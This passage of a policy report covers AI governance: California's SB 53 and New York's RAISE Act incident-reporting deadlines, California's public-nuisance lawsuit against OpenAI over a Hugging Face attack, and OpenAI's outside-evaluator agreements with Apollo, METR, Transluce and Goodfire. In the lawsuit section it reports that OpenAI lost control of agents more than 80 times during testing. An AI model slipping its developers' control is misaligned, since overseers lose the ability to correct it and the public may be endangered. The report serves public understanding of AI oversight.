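The law has begun to limit companies' freedom to change their frameworks quietly. California's Senate Bill 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). In the EU, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's governance framework responds to both with its yearly assessment and published list of changes. For models covered by the EU rules, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its report on the risks of its most capable models. It can skip an update if it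 plans to release a more capable model within a month. Because companies release models so quickly, this exception could apply often.

Developers must also report serious incidents. California's law gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. These laws could give regulators evidence that a company might otherwise withhold, but they do not set the level of risk at which a company must stop.

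The first major lawsuit relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesman objects that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

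IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, so a court order on how the company tests its models would matter much more.

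The lawsuit may also lead companies to make their frameworks even vaguer. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, so lawyers may advise companies to make fewer specific promises. A law that required specific thresholds would remove the advantage of being vague.

Outside audit is the least developed of these duties. Under its governance framework, OpenAI "may" ask external experts for input but does not have to. In November, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreements to political pressure and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge in which OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

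The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Under its terms, Apollo, one of the assessors, will have a team of six work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

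These terms are better than those of a company-written summary. But the first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to settle whether OpenAI placed a model at the right cyber threshold or whether its safeguards would stop a determined criminal.
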